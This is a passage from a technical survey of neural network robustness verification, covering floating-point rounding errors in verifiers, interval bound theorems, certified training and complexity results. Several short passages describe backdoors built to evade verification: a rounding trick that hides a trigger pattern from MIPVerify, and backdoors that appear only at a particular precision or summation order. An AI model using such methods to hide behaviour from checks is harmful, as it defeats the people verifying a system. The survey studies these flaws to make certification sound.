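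Hwang and colleagues instead round the ends of each interval exactly as the network does. This is sound for the deployed network, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, but it can be wrong for the ideal one. For the sum that adds 2020 first, it gives [0, 0], which contains the computer's result of 0 but not the exact sum, 2020.

### False certificates

Jia and Rinard tested MIPVerify, a verifier that would be decision-complete in exact arithmetic, on two image classifiers. They changed the brightness of test images until MIPVerify only just certified them, then looked for nearby images that the deployed network classified differently. They found one in 82 of 320 cases across five implementations. The count ranged from 8 of 64 for the most resistant implementation to 32 of 64 for one that uses the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less accurate.

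CROWN, whose bounds are looser, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the borderline ones. The looser bounds protected it from rounding errors in this test, but it also issued false certificates when Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves.

Zombori and colleagues designed networks in which a rounding error switches off part of the computation, making MIPVerify's answer wrong over the whole input range, not just near a borderline case. They used the same effect to hide a backdoor in an ordinary classifier, so that a certain pattern in the image triggers behaviour that the verifier does not detect. Very small changes to the weights stop this attack, but they expect that others are possible.

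Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined whether Lipschitz certificates are conservative enough to remain valid despite rounding errors. Murray used a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that calculates with exact fractions and has a formally verified implementation. For three ordinary image classifiers running in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, Murray found false certificates, but only at Euclidean radii between about 4·10⁻⁸ and 2·10⁻⁶. A search among images with 8-bit pixels found no false certificates at the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3.

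The result changed when Murray altered the weights so that the networks add a large constant to the values in the last hidden layer and subtract its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this hardly affects the outputs, and it leaves the certifier's Lipschitz constants unchanged. But in 32-bit arithmetic, numbers just below 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.02 to 1,000,000 has no effect. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, and Murray's search found that 24 of these certificates were false. For an altered CIFAR-10 classifier, the search found that 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false. The true numbers may be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples.

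Murray also describes earlier work in which a backdoor depends on the machine instead of the input. The hidden behaviour appears only with a particular order of summation or a particular precision, so testing the network on another machine might not reveal it.

### How current verifiers perform

In July 2026, Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, reported tests of four existing verifiers and their own solver, JET. They chose nine problems from a VNN-COMP 2025 benchmark that was designed to catch incorrect verifiers. Many verifiers first try to find a counterexample by attacking the network. Tsao and Talbot switched these attacks off to test the solving procedures themselves, and set a limit of five minutes per problem:

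| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, ordinary processor | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, ordinary processor | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Every wrong answer certified a network that has a counterexample. In the competition itself, with attacks switched on, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT solved the whole benchmark without a wrong answer. An attack that finds a counterexample can settle a problem before the solving procedure makes a mistake, but if the attack misses the counterexample, the procedure can still issue a false certificate.

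Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong answers to rounding. The test doesn't prove this, because a programming error could produce the same results. Nine problems are also too few to estimate how often wrong answers occur.

PyRAT's results show that outward rounding can slow verification. On a CPU, PyRAT guarantees correct rounding by repeatedly switching the hardware between rounding down and rounding up, and it solved only one problem within the time limit. Its GPU version relies on PyTorch, which gives no control over the rounding direction, so it has no such guarantee.

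JET rounds outward on a GPU. It gives every neuron an interval and tightens these intervals forwards from the input and backwards from the condition for a counterexample. If this doesn't settle the problem, it bisects the input box and tests the midpoints of the pieces. It gives up on a piece once its width is at most 10⁻⁶. In this test JET made no mistakes, but it gave only two answers, both counterexamples, so it completed no proofs of robustness.

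### Covering the deployed network's errors

A deployed network's output changes in small steps, like the staircase in Goodfellow's objection to CLEVER. Two extremely close inputs can fall on different steps, so the network has no useful Lipschitz constant. Murray therefore uses the ideal network's constant L and bounds the rounding errors separately.

Let g be the ideal lead of the predicted class over a rival, and ĝ the lead that the deployed network computes. Suppose rounding changes the lead by at most E₀ at the input x₀, and by at most E anywhere within distance ε of it. Then for every x in that ball

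```
ĝ(x) ≥ g(x) − E
     ≥ g(x₀) − L·ε − E
     ≥ ĝ(x₀) − E₀ − L·ε − E
```

If the last line is positive for every rival class, the deployed network's predicted class cannot change. With a computed lead of 0.6, L = 3 and ε = 0.19, the lead minus L·ε is 0.03, so the certificate holds if E₀ + E is below 0.03.

To find E, Murray follows the error through the layers. Each layer can amplify the error it receives and adds new rounding errors, which grow with the size of the numbers and the number of terms in each sum. Another check excludes overflow, which occurs when a result is too large for the format. For a sum of 3,072 terms, the relative error bound is about 0.0002 in 32-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic it exceeds 1 and is useless.

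The method can tighten its bounds by running the network in 64 bits as well and measuring how far the 32-bit values deviate. The table gives the share of test inputs certified:

| Classifier | Ideal network | 32-bit network | 32-bit network, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
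| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

The loss is largest for CIFAR-10, where the inputs have very large norms compared with the certified radius. Large inputs increase the bound on the rounding errors, while the term L·ε, which rounding does not change, is small by comparison because ε is small. In 64-bit arithmetic, the method certifies exactly as many inputs as it does for the ideal network. It also rejects all the known false certificates and certifies nothing for the altered networks at the usual radii.

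Certifying one input takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. Murray compared the method with GPUPoly, a verifier that also accounts for the deployed network's rounding. GPUPoly's 32-bit mode worked well for MNIST, but on four other image classifiers it certified at most 0.02% of the test images with a correct class.

Murray's proof requires activation functions that a computer evaluates without rounding, such as ReLU, so it doesn't yet cover tanh or sigmoid. It also assumes that the hardware follows the standard rules for floating-point arithmetic.

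Jia and Rinard suggest removing the rounding errors instead, by restricting the weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes. For example, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 exactly. If a network uses only whole numbers and its sums stay below this limit, the order of summation doesn't change the result. The verifier and the deployed network can then compute the same function, but the network has to work well with coarser weights.

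### What a checked proof leaves to trust

Murray checked the theory behind the new certifier in Rocq, a proof checker like Isabelle. AI tools helped write the proofs, but Rocq checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it. A person still has to check that the definitions and theorems express what was intended, and that the few facts assumed without proof, here about matrix norms, are true.

The program that issues Murray's certificates is not part of the checked proof. It consists of about 2,000 lines of Python, which Murray audited and compared with the output of Tobler and colleagues' certifier. A programming mistake could still produce a false certificate, even though the theorem is correct. Tobler and colleagues verified their certifier itself, but for the ideal network. The methods therefore leave different things to trust:

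| Method | What the guarantee covers | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| lipDT | Lipschitz constant of the ideal network | The program and its interval library; that the deployed network's rounding errors are harmless |
| JET | Verification of the ideal network | The solver's code; that the deployed network's rounding errors are harmless |
| Tobler and colleagues' certifier | Certified radius of the ideal network | That the deployed network's rounding errors are harmless |
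| Murray's certifier | Certified radius of the deployed network | The Python program, the assumed facts about matrices, and the hardware |

Formal verification was also slow. For the CIFAR-10 network, Tobler and colleagues' method, which uses exact fractions, takes tens of hours to bound how much each layer can stretch its input. Murray's program does this in 19.5 seconds, using 64-bit numbers and a proved bound on its rounding errors.

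Another approach is to translate the network into a C program and apply general software verifiers to it. The C code specifies the order of operations, which an ONNX file does not. But according to Murray, these verifiers solve few problems even in a benchmark whose largest networks have 170,000 parameters, fewer than the smallest network in Murray's own tests.

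## Can networks be built or trained so that interval arithmetic certifies them?

Interval bounds depend on how a network computes a function, not just on the function. Splitting the input region can tighten loose bounds, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The alternative is to choose a network for which one pass of IBP gives tight bounds without splitting. Such a network exists for every continuous function if we accept a small error, but if we accept none, it doesn't exist even for |x|. Training can produce networks that IBP certifies, but they are less accurate than ordinarily trained ones.

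### Two networks for one function

Take the function that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Both of these networks compute it:

```
N₁(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)
N₂(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))
```

On [0, 2] the true range is [0, 1]. For N₁, IBP gives 1 − [0, 2] + [0, 1] = [−1, 2]. For N₂ it gives ReLU([−1, 1]) = [0, 1], which is exact. The bound for N₁ is loose because x appears twice, which causes the dependency problem. In N₂, x appears only once, and the outer ReLU removes the impossible negative values.

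Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, start from a similar pair and prove that for every continuous function f on a closed and bounded region and every δ > 0, there is a ReLU network N such that, on every box B in the region, IBP's lower and upper bounds for N are within δ of the minimum and maximum of f. The same network works for all boxes. For single points, the result reduces to the classical universal approximation theorem, which states that networks can approximate any continuous function.

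The construction cuts the function f into slices by height. If f takes values between 0 and 1, for example, it can be cut into ten slices of height 0.1. The slice from 0.3 to 0.4 equals 0 where f is below 0.3, f − 0.3 where f is between 0.3 and 0.4, and 0.1 where f is above 0.4. The slices add up to f. Baader and colleagues build a network for each slice whose IBP output always lies within [0, 0.1]. The output is exactly 0.1 if f is at least 0.1 above the slice on the whole box, and exactly 0 if f is at least 0.1 below it on the whole box.

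On a box where f ranges from 0.43 to 0.58, the three lowest slices contribute exactly 0.1 each and the three highest contribute exactly 0. Each of the four middle slices contributes a value in [0, 0.1], so IBP's interval lies inside [0.3, 0.7]. The error at each end is less than the height of two slices, and thinner slices make it as small as we like.

To build the network for one slice, we lay a grid over the input region. For each rectangular block of grid cells on which f lies above the slice, we build a "bump", a small network that outputs 1 on the block and falls to 0 before the next grid points. We sum the bumps and clip the sum at 1. If an input box lies inside one of the blocks, that block's bump is 1 and the other bumps are at least 0, so the clipped sum is exactly 1. Bumps for single cells would not be enough, because an input box that straddles two cells lies inside neither.

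These networks are enormous because they need so many blocks. With ten cells per side, each coordinate has 55 possible intervals, so a slice may need up to 55ⁿ bumps for n inputs, which is about 2.5·10¹⁷ for n = 10.

### The cost of finding such a network

In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extended the theorem to most common activation functions. They call an activation function squashable if it can be used to build an increasing function that levels off at both ends. Sigmoid and tanh already level off, and ReLU can be composed into ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 and stays there. Multiplying the input of such a function by a large number turns it into almost a step, and the difference of two steps is a bump. With ReLU, their bump needs 4n + 2 neurons for n inputs, compared with 10n − 3 in the earlier construction,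 but the number of bumps is still exponential.

Wang and colleagues also prove that no fast general method can exist, under the usual assumption that P ≠ NP. For a network whose inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1, computing the output range with an error of at most δ at each end is NP-hard for any δ < 1/2, while for δ ≥ 1/2 the answer [1/2, 1/2] is always accurate enough.

The proof turns a logical formula into a network, with one input per variable, 1 − x for "not x", and steep steps for "and" and "or". The network's maximum is above 1/2 + δ if some assignment makes the formula true, and at most 1/2 − δ otherwise. Even a rough estimate of the maximum would therefore decide whether the formula can be true, which is an NP-complete problem. A fast procedure that converts any network into an equivalent one with tight interval bounds would solve the same problem, because one pass of IBP on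 the new network would give its maximum.

This result concerns the worst case when converting arbitrary networks. Training on real data could still produce a network with tight bounds, since it can arrive at a function that is easier to bound tightly.

Suppose a classifier f assigns one class when f(x) < 0.5 and the other class otherwise, and is robust at radius ε on finitely many inputs. Suppose also that f stays at least δ′ > 0 away from 0.5 on the ε-balls around these inputs. The approximation theorem then gives a network that approximates f with an error below δ′. This network assigns the same classes to these inputs, and a single pass of IBP proves it robust at each of them. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training fails to find such a network, the network was too small or the optimiser failed.

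### Three points that defeat every network

Mirman and colleagues proved limits in the other direction. Their main example has three inputs on a line: −2 and 2 have a negative label and 0 has a positive one. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust at every radius below 1. They show a robust network for which IBP nevertheless returns [−1, 1] on each of the intervals [−3, −1], [−1, 1] and [1, 3]. The following network behaves this way:

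```
s    = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)
N(x) = ReLU(s − 2) + ReLU(2 − s) − 1
```

Here s is |x|, and N is positive between −1 and 1 and negative between 1 and 3 and between −3 and −1.

| Inputs | IBP's interval for s | True outputs | IBP's interval for N |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−3, −1] | [1, 3] | [−1, 0] | [−1, 1] |
| [−1, 1] | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| [1, 3] | [1, 3] | [−1, 0] | [−1, 1] |

In the middle row, IBP loses precision in computing s, because it allows ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) to be 1 at the same time. In the other two rows, the bounds on s are exact, and IBP loses precision when the next layer adds ReLU(s − 2) and ReLU(2 − s). The bounds are tighter on smaller intervals. On [−ε, ε], IBP gives [1 − 2ε, 1], so it certifies the middle point up to a radius of 0.5, half the true radius.

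A network with a steeper transition does better:

N′(x) = 2·ReLU(1 − 5·ReLU(x − 0.9)) + 2·ReLU(1 − 5·ReLU(−x − 0.9)) − 3.

IBP gives exactly 1 on [−0.9, 0.9] and exactly −1 on [1.1, 2.9] and [−2.9, −1.1], so it certifies all three points at radius 0.9. Between 0.9 and 1.1 the output falls from 1 to −1, a slope of −10. A network of the same form for radius 0.99 needs a slope of −100.

Mirman and colleagues prove that no ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, lets IBP certify all three points at every radius below 1. If one did, its output would be positive just inside [−1, 1] and negative just outside, so by continuity it would be 0 at both −1 and 1. By their central theorem, if a network gives the same output at two different points, then IBP's bounds for some interval strictly between the points include that output. Here, IBP's bounds for some interval strictly inside [−1, 1] would include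 0, so IBP could not prove that the output is positive there.

In the first network, the pair (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) is (0, 1) at x = −1 and (1, 0) at x = 1. The addition gives 1 for both, and also for their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), which no input produces. For inputs in [−0.5, 0.5], IBP encloses the pair in the square [0, 0.5]², which contains the midpoint. IBP's output bounds therefore include 0 on [−0.5, 0.5], although this interval is well inside the one where the network is positive. The general proof applies this argument to each type of operation. IBP also loses precision on N′, but at a larger radius, and certifies the middle point only up to a radius of 0.95.

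The same theorem shows that no ReLU network that computes |x| has exact interval bounds on every interval, since |x| equals 1 at both −1 and 1.

### The limit for one hidden layer

For networks with a single hidden layer, Mirman and colleagues prove a stronger limit at a fixed radius. The points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly −1 or 1 at each, according to its label. For any α between 0 and 1, IBP cannot certify any network with one hidden layer at radius α on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more such points. This is 9 points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1. At every radius below 1, there are networks with one hidden layer that are robust on these points, so the limit comes from the interval method.

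Once a ReLU is active, it stays active and keeps adding to the width. For example, a zigzag through the points with slopes 1 and −1 can be built from neurons that switch on from left to right. Each turn changes the slope by 2, so it requires a new neuron with slope 2 or −2. After four turns, the absolute slopes of the active neurons add up to 1 + 4·2 = 9, although the true slope is still 1 or −1. On an interval of width 1, IBP's bounds are then 9 wide. Making some of the neurons switch on from right to left spreads the excess width over both ends but doesn't remove it. A second hidden layer solves the problem by clipping, as in N′, so the excess from one turn doesn't reach the next.

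### How both kinds of theorem can be true

In the positive theorems, we choose the network after fixing the allowed error. In the three-point example, each radius below 1 therefore has its own network, with a steeper transition for a larger radius. The negative theorem requires one network for all these radii. As the radius approaches 1, the interval around 0 comes arbitrarily close to the points where the output is 0. The margin δ′ in Wang and colleagues' result then shrinks to zero, and no fixed error is small enough. Their result excludes this case by assuming a positive margin.

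Mirman and colleagues seem to overstate their theorem when they present it as an explanation for the low certified accuracies in practice. The three-point theorem matters only if the required radius is close to half the distance between differently labelled inputs, and the limit at fixed radius applies only to networks with one hidden layer. A more plausible theoretical obstacle is that the known constructions need very steep transitions or a huge number of neurons.

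### Networks with finitely many inputs

On a computer, the inputs are floating-point numbers, so there are finitely many of them. Hwang and colleagues proved in 2025 that the approximation theorem holds with no approximation error in this setting. For every real function on [−1, 1]ⁿ, continuous or not, they construct a floating-point network whose interval bounds equal the minimum and maximum of the rounded function on every box. The interval calculation uses the same rounding as the network. So for every robust classifier on floating-point inputs, there is a network with the same predictions that IBP certifies at the same radius.

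The three-point argument fails in floating-point arithmetic because it relies on continuity. A real-valued network that changes sign has to pass through 0, but a floating-point network can output 1 at one number and −1 at the next. The theorem also requires exact bounds on only finitely many boxes, whereas in exact arithmetic it would require them on infinitely many.

Hwang and colleagues show that their theorem holds even when the activation function is the identity. In exact arithmetic, such a network can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, but in floating-point arithmetic, the rounding in each operation provides the nonlinearity that the theorem needs.

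The earlier constructions do not carry over directly. Baader and colleagues build their bumps from a small network for the minimum of two numbers:

min(x, y) = ½·(ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)).

For x = 1 and y = 10⁻⁹, 32-bit arithmetic rounds both x + y and x − y to 1, so the result is 0 instead of 10⁻⁹. Hwang and colleagues therefore designed a new construction, which also avoids overflow in the hidden layers.

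Their theorem proves that suitable networks exist but gives little information about networks of practical size. There are 2ᴷ ways to divide K possible inputs into two classes, but B bits can encode at most 2ᴮ different networks. Most classifiers therefore need a network about as large as a table listing the class of every input. Useful classifiers are far from typical, so they may need much smaller networks.

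### Whether tighter relaxations remove the limit

IBP is the loosest of the common methods, and one might expect tighter ones to avoid its limits. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, examined this for piecewise linear functions. They asked for which functions some ReLU network has exact bounds on every box:

| Method | Increasing functions of one input | Convex functions of one input | All functions of one input | max(x, y) |
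|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no | no |
| Linear bounds with a fixed lower line | yes | yes | open | no |
| Triangles | yes | yes | open | no |
| Several neurons together | yes | yes | yes | yes |

IBP is exact for increasing functions because one can build them from ramps that level off at both ends. Every ramp is lowest at the left end of an interval and highest at the right end, so adding their bounds gives the exact range of the sum. The function |x| is convex but not increasing. When it is written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), IBP gives [0, 2] on [−1, 1]. The triangle relaxation gives the exact maximum of 1, because the upper edges of its two triangles, 0.5x + 0.5 and −0.5x + 0.5, add up to 1.

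With two inputs, all methods that treat each neuron separately fail on a function as simple as max(x, y), which the network y + ReLU(x − y) computes. On the square [0, 1]², x − y ranges over [−1, 1], so the triangle relaxation gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ 0.5(x − y) + 0.5. This bounds the output by 0.5(x + y) + 0.5, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1.

Baader, Müller and colleagues show that for every ReLU network that computes max(x, y), there is a small box on which its triangle bounds are no better than those of y + ReLU(x − y). The box surrounds a point on the diagonal x = y near which the network's neurons have kinks only along the diagonal. But max(x, y) increases in both inputs, so evaluating it at the lower-left and upper-right corners of any box gives its exact range there.

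Methods that treat several quantities together can use more information. In the square, x is at most 1, so ReLU(x − y) is at most 1 − y, and therefore y + ReLU(x − y) is at most 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, use this example to show what such methods gain. They also prove that even a method that computes the best possible convex set for each layer can have an arbitrarily large error on some networks.

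In their example, the first layer maps the square [−1, 1]² onto a triangle with two spikes, which end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose minimum on this set is 1. Any convex set that contains the ends of both spikes also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the value is 0, so the lower bound is at most 0. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 increases the error to at least 1,000. The result also holds for methods that treat a fixed fraction of the layers together, for any fraction less than 1. Mao and colleagues checked all their proofs in Lean, a proof checker.

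Mao and colleagues also prove that every continuous piecewise linear function has a network for which the best layer-by-layer method gives exact bounds. The proof first computes the exact range and then appends layers that clip the output to it, so it gives no practical method. The theorem also fixes a single input region, where clipping makes even IBP exact. On [0, 1]², for example, IBP bounds m = y + ReLU(x − y) by [0, 2]. Appending 1 − ReLU(1 − m) leaves the function unchanged on this box and tightens the bounds to [0, 1]. The theorem is therefore not evidence that treating neurons together is better, though Mao and colleagues present it that way. The max example is better evidence, because its joint bounds are exact on every box.

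All these impossibility results concern exact bounds. Bounds with small errors are always achievable, because the approximation theorem for IBP also applies to every method whose bounds are at least as tight.

### Training with interval bounds

Ordinary training of a classifier minimises the cross-entropy loss. For an input with the correct class c, it is

log(1 + Σ exp(−gⱼ)),

where gⱼ is the lead of c over the rival class j and the sum runs over all rivals. IBP training replaces each lead by the lower bound that IBP computes for the box of radius ε around the input. In the two-class network with outputs 2·ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), the lead at (0.5, 0.4) is 0.6, so the ordinary loss is log(1 + e^(−0.6)) ≈ 0.44. For ε = 0.1, the lower bound on the lead is 0.3 and the loss rises to about 0.55. If the IBP loss of an input is below log 2 ≈ 0.69, every lower bound is positive and IBP certifies the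 input.

The lower bounds are built from weighted sums and ReLUs, so gradient descent can improve the bounds by adjusting the weights. Because the width of the intervals depends on the absolute values of the weights, training favours weights that keep the intervals narrow. This makes the network easy to certify, but also restricts the functions it can learn and lowers its accuracy.

Adversarial training attacks the network during training and minimises the loss at the attacked inputs. This loss is a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball, while the IBP loss is an upper bound. Adversarially trained networks resist attacks well and keep more of their ordinary accuracy, but verifiers can rarely certify them in reasonable time.

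### Why looser bounds can train better

Experiments have consistently shown that training with tighter bounds gives worse networks, even though tighter bounds penalise the network less for errors of the method. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) summarises two explanations from earlier work.

Nikola Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter relaxations make the loss harder to optimise, partly because it becomes discontinuous. For example, CROWN's default rule switches abruptly between two lower lines, so the lower bound for a single ReLU is 0 on [−2, 2] but −1.99 on [−1.99, 2]. A tiny change in the weights can therefore cause a large jump in the loss, which the gradient does not reflect. IBP's bounds change continuously with the weights.

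The second explanation is that training changes the network as well as the bounds. Yuhao Mao and colleagues showed that IBP training produces networks for which IBP is tighter, and that training with other relaxations doesn't have this effect. IBP can therefore be fairly tight on a network trained with it, even though it is loose on an ordinary network.

Neither explanation means that loose bounds are better in principle. Baader, Müller and colleagues point out that tighter relaxations give exact bounds for more networks, at least for functions of one input. They suggest that training with tighter relaxations could produce better networks if someone solved the optimisation problem.

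### Mixing attacks and bounds

The best current methods combine the two kinds of training. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes a simple one, CC-IBP. For each rival class, it replaces the lead in the loss by

(1 − α)·(lead at the attacked input) + α·(IBP's lower bound on the lead),

with α between 0 and 1. If the lead under attack is 0.4, IBP's lower bound is −2 and α is 0.1, the combined value is 0.36 − 0.2 = 0.16. With α = 0 the method is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is IBP training. For values in between, the loss is no longer a valid upper bound on the worst case. This does not endanger soundness, because the certificate comes from a verifier that examines the finished network.

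Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network of the same design that has already been adversarially trained. In De Palma's method, CC-Dist, the new network also learns to reproduce the teacher's values in the last hidden layer. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, instead trains the new network to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on the original images, and adds the IBP loss as a separate term. In a comparison under equal conditions, AD-CERT improved certified accuracy by up to 5.40 percentage points over distillation from the hidden layer.

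### The accuracies reached so far

Most results are for CIFAR-10, with changes measured in the maximum norm and pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Progress has been slow. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues' IBP training reached 32.04% certified accuracy at radius 8/255 and 49.49% ordinary accuracy. In 2021, Mirman and colleagues quoted 60.5% as the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a result for the smaller radius of 2/255. In 2025, Hwang and colleagues still put the best figure below 63%, compared with more than 99% ordinary accuracy for networks trained without regard to robustness. The CIFAR-10 classifier from VNN-COMP 2026 mentioned at the beginning reaches 66.04% at 2/255.

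At radius 2/255, certified accuracy has risen by about 5.5 percentage points since 2021. The 2026 network's ordinary accuracy is still more than 15 points below that of the best uncertified networks. De Palma reports that certified networks are also still less resistant to actual attacks than adversarially trained ones. At 8/255, the best results on CIFAR-10 come from methods based on Lipschitz bounds instead of IBP.

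These certified accuracies usually come from a verifier that splits cases rather than from a single pass of IBP. Networks trained with a mixed loss need such a verifier, which takes far more computation than the bounds used in training. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) relied on one for every dataset except MNIST, running it on a cluster with four H100 graphics processors in each machine. Pure IBP training produces networks that a single pass can certify, but it reduces ordinary accuracy more.

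## Which properties remain hard to certify?

Verifiers that split cases can certify more properties than a single pass of IBP, but they still cannot certify every property. In the worst case, the number of cases grows exponentially with the size of the network. If the output exactly touches the threshold, refining the bounds may never show whether the property holds. For networks with sigmoid or tanh activations, nobody knows whether there is an algorithm that always gives a correct yes-or-no answer. Many realistic changes to an input, such as those from a moving camera, produce a set of inputs that is not a box.

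### Neurons as logic gates

Guy Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some input satisfies one list of linear inequalities while the network's output on it satisfies another. In certification, such an input is a counterexample. Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both halves of the 2017 proof and repaired them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

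A problem is in NP if a short hint lets a program confirm a "yes" quickly. The 2017 proof used the counterexample itself as the hint, but didn't show that some counterexample has few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange's hint instead lists which neurons are on and which are off. With these states fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming finds a matching counterexample in polynomial time. This counterexample also has few enough digits, which supplies the step missing from the 2017 proof. A network with k ReLU neurons has at most 2ᵏ such lists, so the problem is easy when k is small, however many inputs the network has.

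The other half shows that the problem is as hard as any in NP, by turning logical formulas into networks. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or negated variables by "or". The question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, neurons can act as gates:

```
not x        = 1 − x
x or y or z  = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z)
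```

For "and", the network adds up the clauses' outputs and checks that the sum equals the number of clauses.

These gates work only if every input is 0 or 1, but a network also accepts fractions. Katz and colleagues added a part to detect fractions, ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1). Its output was meant to lie in [0, ε] only for x near 0 or 1, but it does so for every x in [0, 1]. For ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, for example, the output is 0. Sälzer and Lange instead use |x − ½| − ½, which two ReLUs can compute and which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1.

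A single hidden layer is enough. The formula "(X or Y) and (not X or not Y)", with two variables per clause to keep it short, becomes

N(x, y) = |x − ½| + |y − ½| − ReLU(1 − x − y) − ReLU(x + y − 1).

The first two terms are largest when the inputs are 0 or 1, and each of the others subtracts 1 if the assignment violates its clause. N is 1 at (1, 0), which satisfies the formula, and 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Adding the clauses "X or not Y" and "not X or Y" makes the formula unsatisfiable, and the maximum of N drops to 0.

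With n variables, the maximum is n/2 if some assignment satisfies the formula and at most n/2 − 1 otherwise. Fractional inputs don't raise the maximum, because moving an input by d away from 0 or 1 lowers the first part of N by d and reduces the penalty of any one violated clause by at most d.

This is also a question about local robustness. Suppose one class leads by n/2 − ½ − N(x). The lead is positive at the centre of the box [0, 1]ⁿ, and it stays positive on the whole box exactly when the formula has no solution. Even certifying one input of a network with one hidden layer is therefore hard in the worst case. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard even if every weight and bias is 0, a fixed negative value or a fixed positive value.

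It is easier to confirm that a network is not robust than to confirm that it is. We can confirm that it is not robust by running it on a counterexample, but no known method gives every robust network an equally short proof. In VNN-COMP, the organisers often don't know the right answer in advance, so they can penalise a false certificate only if some tool finds a valid counterexample.

### Approximating the Lipschitz constant

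Jordan and Dimakis prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee even a rough estimate of a network's Lipschitz constant, if the exponential time hypothesis is true. This hypothesis is that no algorithm solves 3SAT in less than exponential time. Let d be the length of the network's description, which grows at least in proportion to the numbers of inputs and neurons. Then for any constant c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm always comes within a factor of about d^(1−c) of the Lipschitz constant. Such an algorithm therefore cannot guarantee a factor of 10, or even √d. The theorem covers changes measured in the maximum norm and in the sum of absolute values.

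Their proof uses a problem about graphs, which consists of finding the largest set of points with no two joined by an edge (an independent set). A small network illustrates the connection. Take three points A, B and C, with edges from A to B and from B to C, and let

```
N = ReLU(100t + a − b − ½)
  + ReLU(100t + b − a − c − ½)
  + ReLU(100t + c − b − ½)
```

for a, b and c in [0, 1] and |t| ≤ 1/400. The first neuron is on only if a is greater than b, and the second only if b is greater than both a and c. Neurons of neighbouring points are therefore never on together, but those of A and C can be. Each active neuron adds 100 to the slope in t. With A and C on, the slopes are 200, 1, −2 and 1, so the Lipschitz constant is 204. If we also join A and C, and subtract c in the first neuron and a in the third, only one neuron can be on at a time and the constant falls to 103. Estimating the constant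 thus amounts to estimating the size of the largest independent set, which is one of the hardest quantities to approximate.

This theorem only excludes a fast bound that is guaranteed to be tight for every network. Zhou and colleagues infer from it that Lipschitz methods are either scalable or validated, but not both. That inference is too strong, because the product of the layers' norms is a valid upper bound and takes almost no time to compute.

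The theorem also doesn't assume general position, so it leaves open whether networks in general position are equally hard. Changing the weights slightly to put a network in general position doesn't settle this, because the Lipschitz constant can jump. For example, it is 0 for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), but 1 for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + b) for any nonzero b.

### When the margin is zero

Refining boxes may never settle a borderline case, as with the earlier bound L ≤ 3, even if a counterexample exists. Consider

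N(x) = ReLU(3x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 3x), for x in [0, 1],

which equals |3x − 1|, and ask whether N is always greater than 0. It isn't, because N(1/3) = 0. But bisection cuts the interval only at fractions such as 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8, so it never tests 1/3. The piece that contains 1/3 always has the lower bound 0, which neither proves the property nor refutes it, and the program runs forever. With any other threshold, it would finish.

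For ReLU networks with rational weights, this is a limitation of the method, not of the problem. Splitting on the neurons gives N(x) = 3x − 1 in one case, and linear programming finds the minimum 0 at x = 1/3, so the verifier correctly returns "no". The solver must use exact fractions, because rounding may put the minimum slightly above or below 0.

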